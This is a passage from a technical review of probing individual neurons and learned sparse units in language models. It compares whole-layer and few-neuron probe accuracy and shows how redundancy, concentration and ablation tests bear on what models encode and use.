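| Union of narrower features | Low | High | Usually one |
| Conjunction of broader features | High | Low | All |
| Superposition | High | Low | All |

Precision and recall don't distinguish the last two rows either. All the word-pair neurons had higher recall than precision, which fits both superposition and a conjunction. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at what else activates each neuron. A conjunction is more likely if one neuron's false alarms are all women and another's are all footballers, while superposition is more likely if the false alarms are unrelated phrases.

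This requires judgment, and a neuron's first label is often wrong. When Gurnee and colleagues looked at the average activation for each token, they found that the athlete neurons responded to their sports in general, except for the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada. Real models can also mix the arrangements or spread them over several layers, and a probe on one layer would miss an arrangement that is spread out.

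### Probes on sparse-autoencoder units

If a gap arises because features don't line up with neurons, a better set of coordinates should shrink it. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to find one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer with only 512 MLP neurons. In its basic form, a sparse autoencoder re-expresses an activation vector *h* as a much longer list *z* and then reconstructs *h* from it:

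z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

h′ = W_d z + b_d

Training favours an accurate reconstruction from a *z* whose entries are mostly zero. Each entry is a unit, which researchers hope will correspond to a single feature.

Sparse autoencoder units do seem less mixed than residual-stream coordinates. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, selected the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. In Gemma-2-2B, all four parts of speech shared about 38% of these units when the units were ordinary coordinates, but about 18% when they came from a 16,000-unit autoencoder. A score for how well the average unit's activations separate the parts of speech rose from 0.343 to 0.539 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any unit active for only one class automatically scores 1, which favours rarely active units. The score also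 describes the average unit, whereas a *k*-neuron probe uses the best ones.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested such units as inputs to probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B at the last token and layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. For the autoencoder probes, they ranked units by the difference between their average activations in the two classes and trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128. The ordinary probes received the whole activation vector and used five methods: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

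To avoid favouring the side with more variants, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose one probe for each task, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with autoencoder probes added. Adding them changed the choice to an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and slightly lowered the average test AUC. Autoencoder probes also gave no average advantage when training data were scarce, when one class was much more common or when some labels were wrong.

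They did worse than logistic regression on the whole layer when the test examples differed systematically from the training examples. One unit detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French, because it responded to the English words. In another test, language models judged about a quarter of the labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to be wrong. On those sentences, a classifier based on one unit agreed with the corrected labels more often than a whole-layer probe did, although both did about equally well on the full test set.

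How a probe combines tokens can also change the result. With the last token only, autoencoder probes beat ordinary ones on 2.2% of datasets. In a test on 60 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues gave the autoencoder probe each unit's highest activation over the whole text, and its share of wins rose to 19.6%, but the ordinary probe still used only the last token. When they added an ordinary probe that learned which tokens to use, the share fell to 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues more generally that favourable and unfavourable results for autoencoder probes need not conflict, because the studies differ in their units, classifiers, treatment of tokens and baselines.

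Using a single layer may put sparse probes at a disadvantage. A model might represent a property with a few units at layer 12 but only indirectly at layer 20, where a whole-layer probe could still combine many weak clues and a probe on 16 units could not. Choosing the layer where ordinary probes do best makes this disadvantage more likely. A fairer test would use validation data to choose a layer separately for each method and task. This could narrow the difference in accuracy, but how much would have to be tested.

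Another possible explanation is that the labels don't correspond to features of the model. Even a perfect autoencoder would then have no single unit that matches the label "front-page headline", while a whole-layer probe could still combine whatever is useful. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) removes this possibility by using artificial activations built from known features, so every label is a true feature. On the 4,096 most common features, ordinary probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, whereas the best autoencoder design reached about 0.88. At least part of the shortfall in such tests therefore comes from autoencoders failing to recover the features accurately.

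Probes on autoencoder units are sometimes as accurate as probes on raw activations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compared the two on eight text-classification datasets, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 16,384 units, and both averaged 92.21% accuracy. A slower method, which solves a separate optimisation problem to find the active units for each input, reached 92.38%, a gain about the size of the measurement error. On tasks like these, re-expressing the layer in sparser units can preserve the information a linear probe uses, but there is little sign that it makes the property easier to read.

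### Neurons against learned units

These studies mostly compare learned units with a whole layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared them with MLP neurons at the same *k*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. The models were from the newer Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, whose MLPs compute each neuron as the product of two terms:

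a_i = σ(g_i) u_i

Here g_i and u_i are different weighted sums of the MLP's input, and σ is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. Such a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and different input directions produce the two cases. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore counted each neuron as two units, one per sign.

They used the same 113 tasks, ranked units by the difference between class averages, and took the best layer for each task. The table shows average AUC for four of the models, with the neuron score first and the transcoder unit score second.

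| Model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 / 0.843 | 0.908 / 0.888 | 0.925 / 0.911 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 / 0.829 | 0.902 / 0.877 | 0.921 / 0.900 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 / 0.849 | 0.899 / 0.888 | 0.919 / 0.907 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.855 / 0.811 | 0.881 / 0.858 | 0.902 / 0.879 |

Neurons did better in all nine comparisons at every *k*. The best layer was chosen using the test data, so all of these scores are somewhat too high. The experiment has no whole-layer probe, so it doesn't measure the accuracy gap or settle the objection about using one layer. But it shows that single MLP neurons in current models are informative about many ordinary properties, and that a transcoder's units aren't necessarily more informative, even though there are many more of them.

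Single transcoder units identified word pairs clearly better than single neurons did. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended Gurnee and colleagues' test to 1,500 common pairs, again with negative examples that contained only one of the words. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.891, eight neurons had 0.991 and a single transcoder unit had 0.988. The text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the word pair for 75.6% of pairs with transcoder units and for none with neurons. In this more modern model, as with "social security" in Pythia, several neurons together identify a pair, but no neuron is reserved for it.

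The check also shows that a high score reveals little about what a unit represents. Two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B had similar AUCs on this task, but the chosen unit's strongest activation contained the word pair in 21.7% of cases for one transcoder and 2.6% for the other.

Neurons do so well partly because many transcoder units are close copies of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a unit a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, such units made up 8.9% of the transcoder but 63.8% of its activations. They were much rarer in early layers, which fits Gurnee and colleagues' evidence that superposition is strongest there. The remaining units were less stable. In nearly every configuration, when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, most of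 the units that appeared in both were neuron features. A *k*-unit score on learned units can therefore depend on the training run that produced them, whereas the neurons of a given model are fixed.

Learned units can still separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 become active, and none is specific to red. Some transcoder units combine two to four neurons and respond to red alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents such features or the transcoder constructs them.

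## What the gap says about distributed and localised encoding

In the example from earlier sections, a whole-layer probe reaches 92% accuracy and a probe on the ten top-ranked neurons reaches 68%. Under the Gaussian model, very different layers could produce these two figures:

- Thinly spread: about 90 neurons are equally weak and have independent noise, and the rest carry nothing.
- Redundant: all neurons but one have the same signal and the same noise, so ten do no better than one. The remaining neuron has no signal, but its noise has a correlation of 0.94 with theirs, so a probe can use it to cancel most of that noise.
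- Concentrated: 18 strong neurons hold the property, and the ranking found only two of them.

The gap is 24 points in every case. Even with a perfect ranking of the neurons, this is the gap at only one value of *k*, and it can differ at others. For the 90 weak neurons, the gap is 24 points at *k* = 10 and zero at *k* = 90. If the layer has 4,096 neurons, those 90 are about 2% of it, so one researcher could call the property distributed and another could call it localised without disagreeing about any measurement.

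### Three measurements that separate the encodings

Three further measurements narrow down the possibilities. All of them require a newly trained probe for each set of neurons.

1. Trace accuracy as *k* grows from one neuron to the whole layer.
2. Draw many random sets of *k* neurons and compare their accuracy with that of the best *k*.
3. Remove the best *k* neurons and probe the rest.

The table gives the predictions for a layer of 1,024 neurons where a whole-layer probe reaches 97.7% accuracy. In the concentrated case, ten equally informative neurons with independent noise encode the property. In the thinly spread case, all 1,024 do. In the redundant case, every neuron has the same signal and the same noise.

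| Encoding | Best *k* neurons | Random *k* neurons | New probe without the best *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Quickly match the layer: 97.7% with 10 | Near chance for small *k*: on average 52% with 10, 68% with 100 | Falls to chance: 50% without 10 |
| Thinly spread | Improve slowly: 58% with 10, 73% with 100 | Improve just as slowly: 58% with 10, 73% with 100 | Hardly changes: 97.7% without 10, 97.1% without 100 |
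| Redundant | Match the layer at once: 97.7% with 1 | Match the layer at once: 97.7% with 1 | Doesn't change: 97.7% |

In these ideal cases, probe accuracy rises slowly as the best neurons are added only if the property is thinly spread. Ten random neurons match the whole layer only if the property is redundant, and removing the ten best neurons makes it unreadable only if it is concentrated. Any two of these measurements are therefore enough to identify the encoding.

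The spread of accuracy across random draws can help distinguish concentrated from thinly spread encoding when the averages are close. With 100 random neurons, the averages are 68% for the concentrated case and 73% for the thinly spread case, which would be hard to tell apart in practice. But in the concentrated case, 36% of the draws contain no informative neuron and score 50%, while most of the others score between 74% and 86%, whereas every draw in the thinly spread case scores 73%.

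Real encodings can mix these patterns. Suppose 50 of the 1,024 neurons are copies of one another and the rest carry no information about the property. A probe on the ten best neurons matches the accuracy of one on the whole layer, and removing those ten doesn't change the layer's accuracy, because 40 copies remain. Yet probes on ten random neurons average only 69%, because most draws include none of the 50. The layer's accuracy falls to chance only when all 50 are gone. Removing more and more neurons until accuracy drops is therefore useful, because the number removed indicates how many carry the property.

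The removal test is misleading if it reuses a probe trained before the removal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removes dimensions associated with a text's language from models' activations. In one model, the original probe had an accuracy of 0.925 after ten dimensions were removed and 0.995 after 100 were removed, so removing more seemed to do less damage. The accuracy of retrained probes never fell below 0.997. *Refit the Probe* also warns that deleting the direction a probe uses doesn't delete the information it read, and notes that the check takes only one more probe fit. The test also depends on the ranking. If the ranking missed the informative neurons, the test leaves them in place, and a concentrated property looks redundant.

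A plot of the whole-layer probe's weights can't replace these measurements. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that the weights of a probe for sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) cluster near zero, with no large outliers among the residual-stream coordinates, and interprets this as a sign that most coordinates carry little signal. That may be right, but an L2 penalty would also produce small, even weights if a thousand coordinates carried copies of the same signal, each sufficient to read the property on its own.

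### Earlier evidence of redundancy

Researchers who compressed language models had already shown indirectly that the models contain redundancy. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) studied it directly, both in whole representations and in individual neurons, partly to guide further compression. That year, Durrani and colleagues attributed the high accuracy of random BERT neurons on supertags to redundancy.

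*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) comes close to a removal test. It ranks the 352,256 MLP neurons of Llama2-7B by how well they indicate a language skill, then trains a separate probe on each successive group of 64, for 5,504 probes per task. Across six tasks, accuracy declined only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest-ranked neurons beat a random baseline. This suggests that the skills are spread across many neurons, because nearly all the groups would be at the baseline if only a few neurons held them. The skills don't seem fully redundant, though, since accuracy would then not decline at all.

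Several encodings can also coexist in one layer. Jalouzot and colleagues predicted the activity of BERT's residual-stream coordinates from grammatical features, and compared models of single coordinates with a model of the whole layer. From layer 4 onwards, the fit for the typical coordinate got worse, which suggests a more distributed code. But the number of coordinates with an exceptionally good fit rose, and the best of them fitted about as well as the whole layer. In layer 5, four groups of coordinates each responded mainly to one feature, such as tense or whether the sentence was a question. The best fit used between 10 and 100 of the 768 coordinates. Whole-layer probes still read the four main features perfectly at every layer.

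### Grammaticality in six open models

A recent study of grammaticality relies more on random sets. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested whether language models distinguish grammatical sentences from merely probable ones. They took 50,000 sentences from news and books and made corrupted copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last token to separate the originals from the corrupted copies. The six models came from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 9 billion parameters.

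The test sentences came from other datasets, including BLiMP, which contains pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". On BLiMP, whole-layer probes at the best layer had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for the probability the model assigned to the sentence.

To test how few coordinates a probe needs, Wang and colleagues joined the vectors from all layers into one long vector and used the lasso to select 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.5% of its coordinates. They trained a new probe on each selection and on 30 random sets of the same size. The smallest selections contained about ten coordinates (roughly 4 in the smallest model and 16 in the largest, calculated from the models' dimensions). Probes on these few coordinates still worked well on BLiMP. Probes on random sets also did better than chance, but probes on the selected coordinates did better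 still, and their advantage grew as the sets got smaller.

This pattern doesn't fit an encoding confined to a few coordinates. Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 coordinates across its 32 layers, and 0.01% of them is about 14. If only ten coordinates carried grammaticality, a random set of 14 would include one of them about once in 940 draws, and probe accuracy averaged over 30 draws would almost certainly be at chance.

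Nor does it fit an even, thin spread with independent noise. Suppose that 14 random coordinates had an AUC of only 0.55. One layer has 4,096 coordinates, nearly 300 times as many, so it would hold nearly 300 times as much *D*² and have an AUC of about 0.98. The best layer of this model actually had an AUC of 0.76 on BLiMP. The simplest explanation is that the coordinates overlap, so each new one mostly repeats what the others carry. (Training on artificially corrupted sentences may also hold back the larger probe more than the smaller ones.)

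Grammaticality therefore seems partly redundant, because a probe can read some of it from small random sets of coordinates, and partly concentrated, because a few coordinates are much better than average. If it were fully redundant, the selected coordinates would have no advantage over random ones. One could measure the balance by removing the selected coordinates, training a new probe, and repeating until accuracy fell.

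These results describe the whole network, so they are not comparable with results from one layer. The percentages can mislead, since 14 coordinates are 0.01% of the pooled vector but 0.34% of a single layer. The lasso could also choose the best coordinates from every layer, and it chose them from many, with the highest concentration in the last. Whole-layer probes, however, did best between layers 8 and 18, so the best layer for a whole-layer probe need not contain the best individual coordinates.

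Pooling neurons across layers also creates redundancy. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so a coordinate often has similar values in neighbouring layers. If one coordinate carried a property from layer 10 to layer 32, it would count as 23 informative neurons in the pooled vector. A random sample from the pool would then make the property look redundantly encoded within each layer, even though each layer had only one informative neuron.

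Finally, a pooled probe, unlike a single-layer one, can subtract a coordinate's value at layer 10 from its value at layer 11 to isolate what the block between them added. The proper ceiling for a pooled few-neuron score is therefore a probe on all the layers together. Subtracting the pooled score from the best layer's score mixes the effect of using fewer neurons with the effect of using more layers.

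### Planning difficulty in Qwen 3.5 27B

The next case has a whole-layer score and a few-neuron score from the same layer, but only at one value of *k*. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave language models 1,040 planning problems of eight types. They used a statistical method from educational testing to infer two difficulty scores for each problem, based on which models solved it. One score, b₁, reflects operational reasoning, such as working out whether an action is possible and what it would change. The other, b₂, reflects structural enumeration, such as working out which situations are reachable.

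They then trained linear probes to predict both difficulty scores from the activity of Qwen 3.5 27B, leaving out one type of problem at a time for testing. The probes worked best at layer 52. The feed-forward part of that layer adds 5,120 numbers to the residual stream, which Huang and colleagues call neurons, although they are not MLP neurons in the sense used here. For each score, they selected the 50 of these numbers most strongly correlated with it, repeating the selection within each training set.

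| Mean squared error | 50 selected units | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ (operational reasoning) | 1.53 | 1.25 |
| b₂ (structural enumeration) | 4.75 | 4.18 |

With 50 units, the error was 22% higher than with the whole layer for b₁ and 14% higher for b₂. Huang and colleagues conclude that a small subset doesn't hold the signal more compactly than the whole layer does. These figures don't show that the signal is spread widely across the layer. A whole layer should give a lower error than 50 of its units for almost any encoding, including one concentrated in 100 units. The ranking also scored each unit separately, so it may have missed a better set of 50. And the comparison used the layer where the whole-layer probe did best on the held-out problems, which gives that probe an advantage.

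Some of the study's other figures point the other way. A baseline that knew only the type of problem had an average error of 4.00 over the two scores. The whole layer reduced this to 2.72, and the two sets of 50 units reduced it to 3.14. So for each target, about 1% of the units gave, on average, two-thirds of the whole layer's improvement. That would be surprising if the signal were spread thinly and evenly with independent noise, but it could reflect either concentration or redundancy. The analysis doesn't include random sets of 50 units, which would help to distinguish between the two.

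Huang and colleagues also found that 2,643 units correlated mainly with b₁ and 2,317 with b₂, together 97% of the layer. This is weaker evidence of wide distribution than the 97% suggests, because the threshold for correlation was low. With about a thousand problems, a correlation of 0.06 is statistically significant, yet it explains less than half a percent of the variance. Problems of the same type are also similar in difficulty, so any unit that responds differently to the eight types, for instance because their wording differs, will probably correlate with difficulty even if it doesn't represent it.

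### Redundant evidence of medical hallucination

Studies of hallucination, in which a model gives a plausible but false answer, come closer to the full set of measurements, and their results differ. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave each of four models about 21,000 medical questions and probed its MLP neurons as it began to answer. At the best layer, they compared all 11,008 or 14,336 neurons with selected and random subsets of many sizes. They ranked neurons by how well each one alone separated hallucinated answers from correct ones.

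The first four rows of the table show their AUC scores. The principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most. The last row is calculated from the study's published counts, as explained below.

| AUC | BioMistral-7B | Meditron-7B | PMC-LLaMA-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.739 | 0.815 |
| Selected neurons | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.767 | 0.863 |
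| 500 random neurons | 0.807 | 0.789 | 0.763 | 0.859 |
| First principal component | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.791 |
| Source of the question alone | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The accuracy gap, measured here in AUC, is negative in every model, meaning the whole-layer probe did worse than the probe on fewer neurons, even when those neurons were chosen at random. The likely reason is overfitting, because the whole-layer probe fit more than 11,000 weights to roughly 17,000 training examples. Performance peaked at about 300 to 750 neurons and declined as more were added.

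Selected neurons did better than random ones mainly below about 50 neurons, and by about 300 the two were level. Of the three ideal encodings, this is closest to redundancy, with some neurons better than others. The principal component supports that reading, because a single direction shared by many neurons does nearly as well as the best sets in three of the four models. The number of neurons that a lasso probe keeps is a poor estimate of the number a probe needs, because the lasso kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons but 500 random ones did about as well.

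However, some of this redundancy may have little to do with hallucination. The questions came from four datasets with very different hallucination rates. PMC-LLaMA, for example, hallucinated on 75% of the questions in one dataset and 7% in another. Ranking questions only by their dataset's hallucination rate would give the AUC in the last row of the table, which for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA is within 0.03 of the best probe's. The datasets also differ in format and subject, and many neurons probably reflect those differences.

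Scores within each dataset are a better guide. They were only about 0.6 for PMC-LLaMA on the two largest datasets, but ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the Llama probes detect more than the source of the question. Comparing selected and random neurons again within a single dataset would show whether that additional signal is redundant too.

### A few neurons, with many substitutes

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern. It measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model produced the words of its answer. A lasso probe over the neurons of all layers then selected fewer than one in a thousand. In Gemma-3-4B, it selected about 35 of the 348,160 MLP neurons.

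On general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, these neurons predicted hallucination with 70–84% accuracy in six models, while random sets of the same size reached 56–68%, a difference of 14 to 20 points in every model. The advantage also held for other kinds of question, except for questions about invented things in Llama-3.1-8B. According to the diagnostic table, an advantage this large rules out full redundancy, but it fits both a truly concentrated property and one copied across a limited group of neurons, as in the example of the 50 copies.

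Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, looked for such substitutes. They repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B with stricter labels, keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. Very small sets of neurons predicted well on some datasets. Predictions from eight neurons had an AUC of 0.974 on biomedical questions, and those from nine had 0.811 on TriviaQA, but those from four had only 0.628 on a set of web search questions.

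The lasso's selection was not unique, though. Across the three datasets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the lasso had not selected. Selections from different resamples of the training data overlapped by 45–69% on average. A probe with an L2 penalty ranked at most a quarter of the lasso's neurons among its own top few, and on one dataset it ranked none of them there. Cavus and colleagues conclude that a small set of neurons can predict hallucination well without being the only place where the signal is found.

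The correlations make substitutes likely but don't prove they exist. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share about half their variance, and the shared half need not be the part that predicts hallucination. The removal test is more direct. If a new probe did just as well without the eight biomedical neurons, other neurons must carry the same information. If its accuracy fell to chance, the signal would be concentrated in those eight, regardless of the correlations.

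These findings conflict less with those of Vankadaru and colleagues than they seem to. The set of about 35 neurons in Gemma-3-4B is within the range where selection also helped in the medical models. The medical study would have reported an advantage for selected neurons if it had tested only 20 neurons, and almost none if it had tested only 500. The studies also probed different activity. Gao and colleagues used the words of the answer and chose neurons from all layers, while the medical study used one layer at the start of the answer. A model's activity while it states a false answer may differ from its activity just before.

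Derogar Odolou and colleagues found that even the dataset can change the result. They probed at the end of the prompt but used neurons from all layers. Their random sets had the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected sets, so the choice of layers could not explain any difference between them. On TriviaQA, selected sets beat random ones in every comparison, and accuracy (measured by AUC) rose quickly over the first few hundred neurons, peaking at 512 in Mistral and 256 in Qwen and Llama.

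On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, selecting neurons by rank worked better than choosing them at random only up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama, and never in Qwen. The signal in Qwen may still not be fully redundant, because the ranking came from a different dataset of factual statements and may not have suited these questions. TruthfulQA also has only 817 questions, so small differences between selected and random sets are hard to detect. Ranking the neurons again on TruthfulQA's own training folds would distinguish a poor ranking from a signal that any neurons can supply.

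## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Whole-layer and *k*-neuron scores both measure how well a separate classifier can predict a property from a network's activity. They don't show whether the network uses that information, because training a probe doesn't involve the layers after the probed layer.

Suppose a later step in the network depends on the layer only through a weighted sum u·h. When the property changes from absent to present, the layer's average activations move by the separations *d*, so the sum moves on average by

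u·d = u_1 d_1 + u_2 d_2 + …

A probe's accuracy depends on *d* and on the noise, but not on *u*. If *u*·*d* is zero, the property has no average effect on that step, however accurately a probe can read it. The neurons that give the most accurate probes also may not affect the network most. For example, one neuron might have a separation of 3 and a later weight of 0.1, and another a separation of 1 and a later weight of 2, both with noise of standard deviation 1. A probe on the first would be 93% accurate and a probe on the second 69%, but the first neuron would change the sum by 0.3 and the second by 2.

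In 2021, Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes can be very accurate for properties a model doesn't need for its task, according to *Before the Choice* (2026). *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the directions that carry a property, deleted them and measured how the model's performance changed.

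A model can use information in one context and override it in another, as Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*. They showed two objects to models that take both images and text, and asked where one object was relative to the other. In 55 cases, a model always chose correctly between two options, such as "left" and "right", but its accuracy fell by at least 80 percentage points when they added a third, such as "behind". On questions where a model wrongly chose the added word, a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token identified the true relation with 99.8% accuracy, averaged over seven models. With blank images, probes scored 13.7%, so the text of the question could not explain the result. The models could use the relation, since they answered correctly with two options, but it did not determine their answer on the questions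 they got wrong with three.

### Ways to intervene

To test whether a network uses certain neurons, researchers change their activations, let the later layers run as usual and look at the output. There are three common methods:

- Ablation sets each neuron to zero or to its average over many inputs.
- Shifting moves each neuron towards the average for another class, h_i → h_i + α_i (q_i(z′) − q_i(z)), where q_i(z) is the neuron's average for class *z* and α_i sets the size of the step.
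- Patching replaces the neuron's activation with the one it has when the network processes a different input.

Ablation tests whether the network needs the neurons, while shifting and patching test whether those neurons can change its output in a particular way. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* measures the effect of ablating a neuron by how much the log-probability of the correct answer drops.

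Any of these changes can impair the model generally, so their effect should be compared with that of changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), masking ten selected neurons in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model made it worse at judging toxicity and sentiment but hardly affected its accuracy on unrelated questions. Masking ten random neurons had little effect on either. Masking 30 or more neurons, whether selected or random, substantially lowered accuracy on the unrelated questions, so worse toxicity and sentiment judgments were no longer evidence that the selected neurons had a specific role in those tasks.

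To show that a network uses what a probe reads, an experiment also has to measure the network's own output. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* measured the verdicts of a separate probe on BERT's activations. It patched activations from AI-written texts into human-written ones at the 53–92 coordinates that the lasso had selected. This changed the probe's verdict on 1.1–8.2% of texts, 10 to 16 times as often as patching random coordinates did. Setting the selected coordinates to their averages barely lowered the probe's accuracy for five of the six text generators. These results show that the probe's inputs are redundant, but they don't show that BERT uses any of them.

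### Shifting and zeroing grammatical neurons

Antverg and Belinkov describe two pitfalls of neuron studies, which are confusing rankings with probes and confusing the information a model encodes with the information it uses. To test which neurons multilingual BERT uses, they changed the top *k* residual-stream coordinates of English, Spanish and French words at the three layers they had probed, then checked which word the model predicted in each position. The model could see the original word, so it would normally repeat it.

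They counted all errors, and separately counted predictions that kept the word's lemma (its dictionary form) but changed the attribute in question. For tense, the second count includes "makes" becoming "made" but not "makes" becoming "prepared". This count helps distinguish control over one attribute from general damage.

For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting 50 neurons changed the gender but kept the lemma in 37% of predictions, with a total error rate of 49%. Zeroing the same neurons did so in 0%, with a total error rate of 1%. In most configurations, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2, or 200–300 at the later layers, without increasing the error rate. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and", and after 600–700 neurons were zeroed it often predicted meaningless punctuation.

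Someone who ran only the ablation might have concluded that the model doesn't use the 50 neurons. The other 718 coordinates probably still identify the word and its gender, so zeroing the 50 removes only a little of the evidence for the right gender. Shifting them likely has more effect because it adds evidence for the wrong one.

The shifts were also large. The multiplier α was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell to zero for the lowest-ranked. A multiplier of 8 shifts a neuron with a separation of 0.2 by 1.6 standard deviations, which is within its normal range, but shifts a neuron with a separation of 2 by 16 standard deviations. The experiment shows that these neurons can control gender, but is weaker evidence that they do so in ordinary text.

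The next table compares the three rankings by the percentage of predictions with the right lemma and a changed attribute, at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping. Each cell lists the values for layers 2, 7 and 12.

| Attribute | Probe weights | Greedy Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39, 37, 51 | 26, 34, 41 | 38, 34, 46 |
| Spanish number | 28, 26, 23 | 19, 20, 16 | 35, 25, 40 |
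| Spanish gender | 29, 29, 26 | 25, 31, 16 | 37, 33, 35 |

Probeless was usually the best of the three rankings for intervening, although it was usually the weakest for probing. It had the highest figure in five of these nine configurations and was within five points of the highest in the others. It also needed fewer neurons, 30–80 compared with 40–150 for the other two. The greedy Gaussian ranking, which gave the best small sets of neurons for probes, was generally the worst for intervening. In XLM-R, a similar multilingual model, Probeless and the ranking by probe weights were jointly the best.

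Part of Probeless's advantage may come from the test itself. The intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to the distance between its class averages, and Probeless selects the neurons for which that distance is largest, so its neurons are moved furthest. A neuron that only cancels noise has the same average in both classes, so the intervention doesn't move it. Giving every ranking the same total shift, or patching in activations from real words, would make the comparison fairer.

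### Redundancy and backup

Gurnee and colleagues tested neurons that respond to a passage's context by fixing one at zero throughout the text. This raised the loss (the model's average prediction error) on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model has about 44 times as many MLP neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a neuron's usefulness to a probe can be a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depend on it.

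Redundancy could explain the smaller effect. If a later step averages 40 neurons with the same signal, removing one neuron removes only 2.5% of that signal. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sparse probe may not select such neurons. The larger model may also use several more specialised neurons, none of which responds to all French text.

Another possible explanation is backup, in which another part of the network does little until a neuron is ablated, then takes over its role. Redundant neurons already carry the information in the intact network, so a new probe can find them there, whereas backup would appear only after the ablation, as a change in later activations that restores part of the lost effect. A researcher could test for backup by holding those later activations at their original values during the ablation. The French result alone does not show which explanation is correct.

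*Refit the Probe* gives a two-neuron example of how redundancy can make ablation misleading. Suppose a layer stores a property *y* twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads only the first neuron. Zeroing that neuron leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read *y* perfectly from the second. The network's performance collapses if its later layers read the first neuron and doesn't change if they read the second. The property remains in the layer either way, so neither result shows whether the network could perform well without it.

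A stronger test removes everything that a linear probe can read:

1. Train a probe and delete the direction it uses.
2. Train a new probe on what remains and delete its direction too.
3. Repeat until no linear probe beats chance.
4. Run the network without any of these directions, and compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions.

*Refit the Probe* applied this to small networks trained on two tasks, one of which was tracking whether a string had an odd or even number of ones. Deleting a single direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the full set of directions removed 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random directions removed at most 3.9%. Many runs reached the limit of 100 directions before probe accuracy fell to chance. The probed property was also the answer each network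 had to produce, so it is unsurprising that the networks used it. The result mainly shows that a near-zero effect from deleting one direction is weak evidence that a network doesn't use the property.

Probe accuracy can peak at a different layer from the one where ablation does the most damage. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned to track how deeply brackets are nested, probe accuracy was highest, at 98.8%, in the last of 12 layers. Deleting the probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier, where it lowered accuracy by 30 points. The gap between whole-layer and few-neuron accuracy at the probe's best layer may therefore describe a layer that the output depends on relatively little.

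Models seem not to use some of the properties that probes can read. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that probes could read nesting depth, a distance, and the bracket at the top of the stack, which is the most recent one still open. Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the attention link to the top-of-stack bracket made performance collapse. The deletion result is good evidence that the models don't use depth or distance, provided that a new probe can no longer read them afterward.

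### Changing the probe's reading without changing the output

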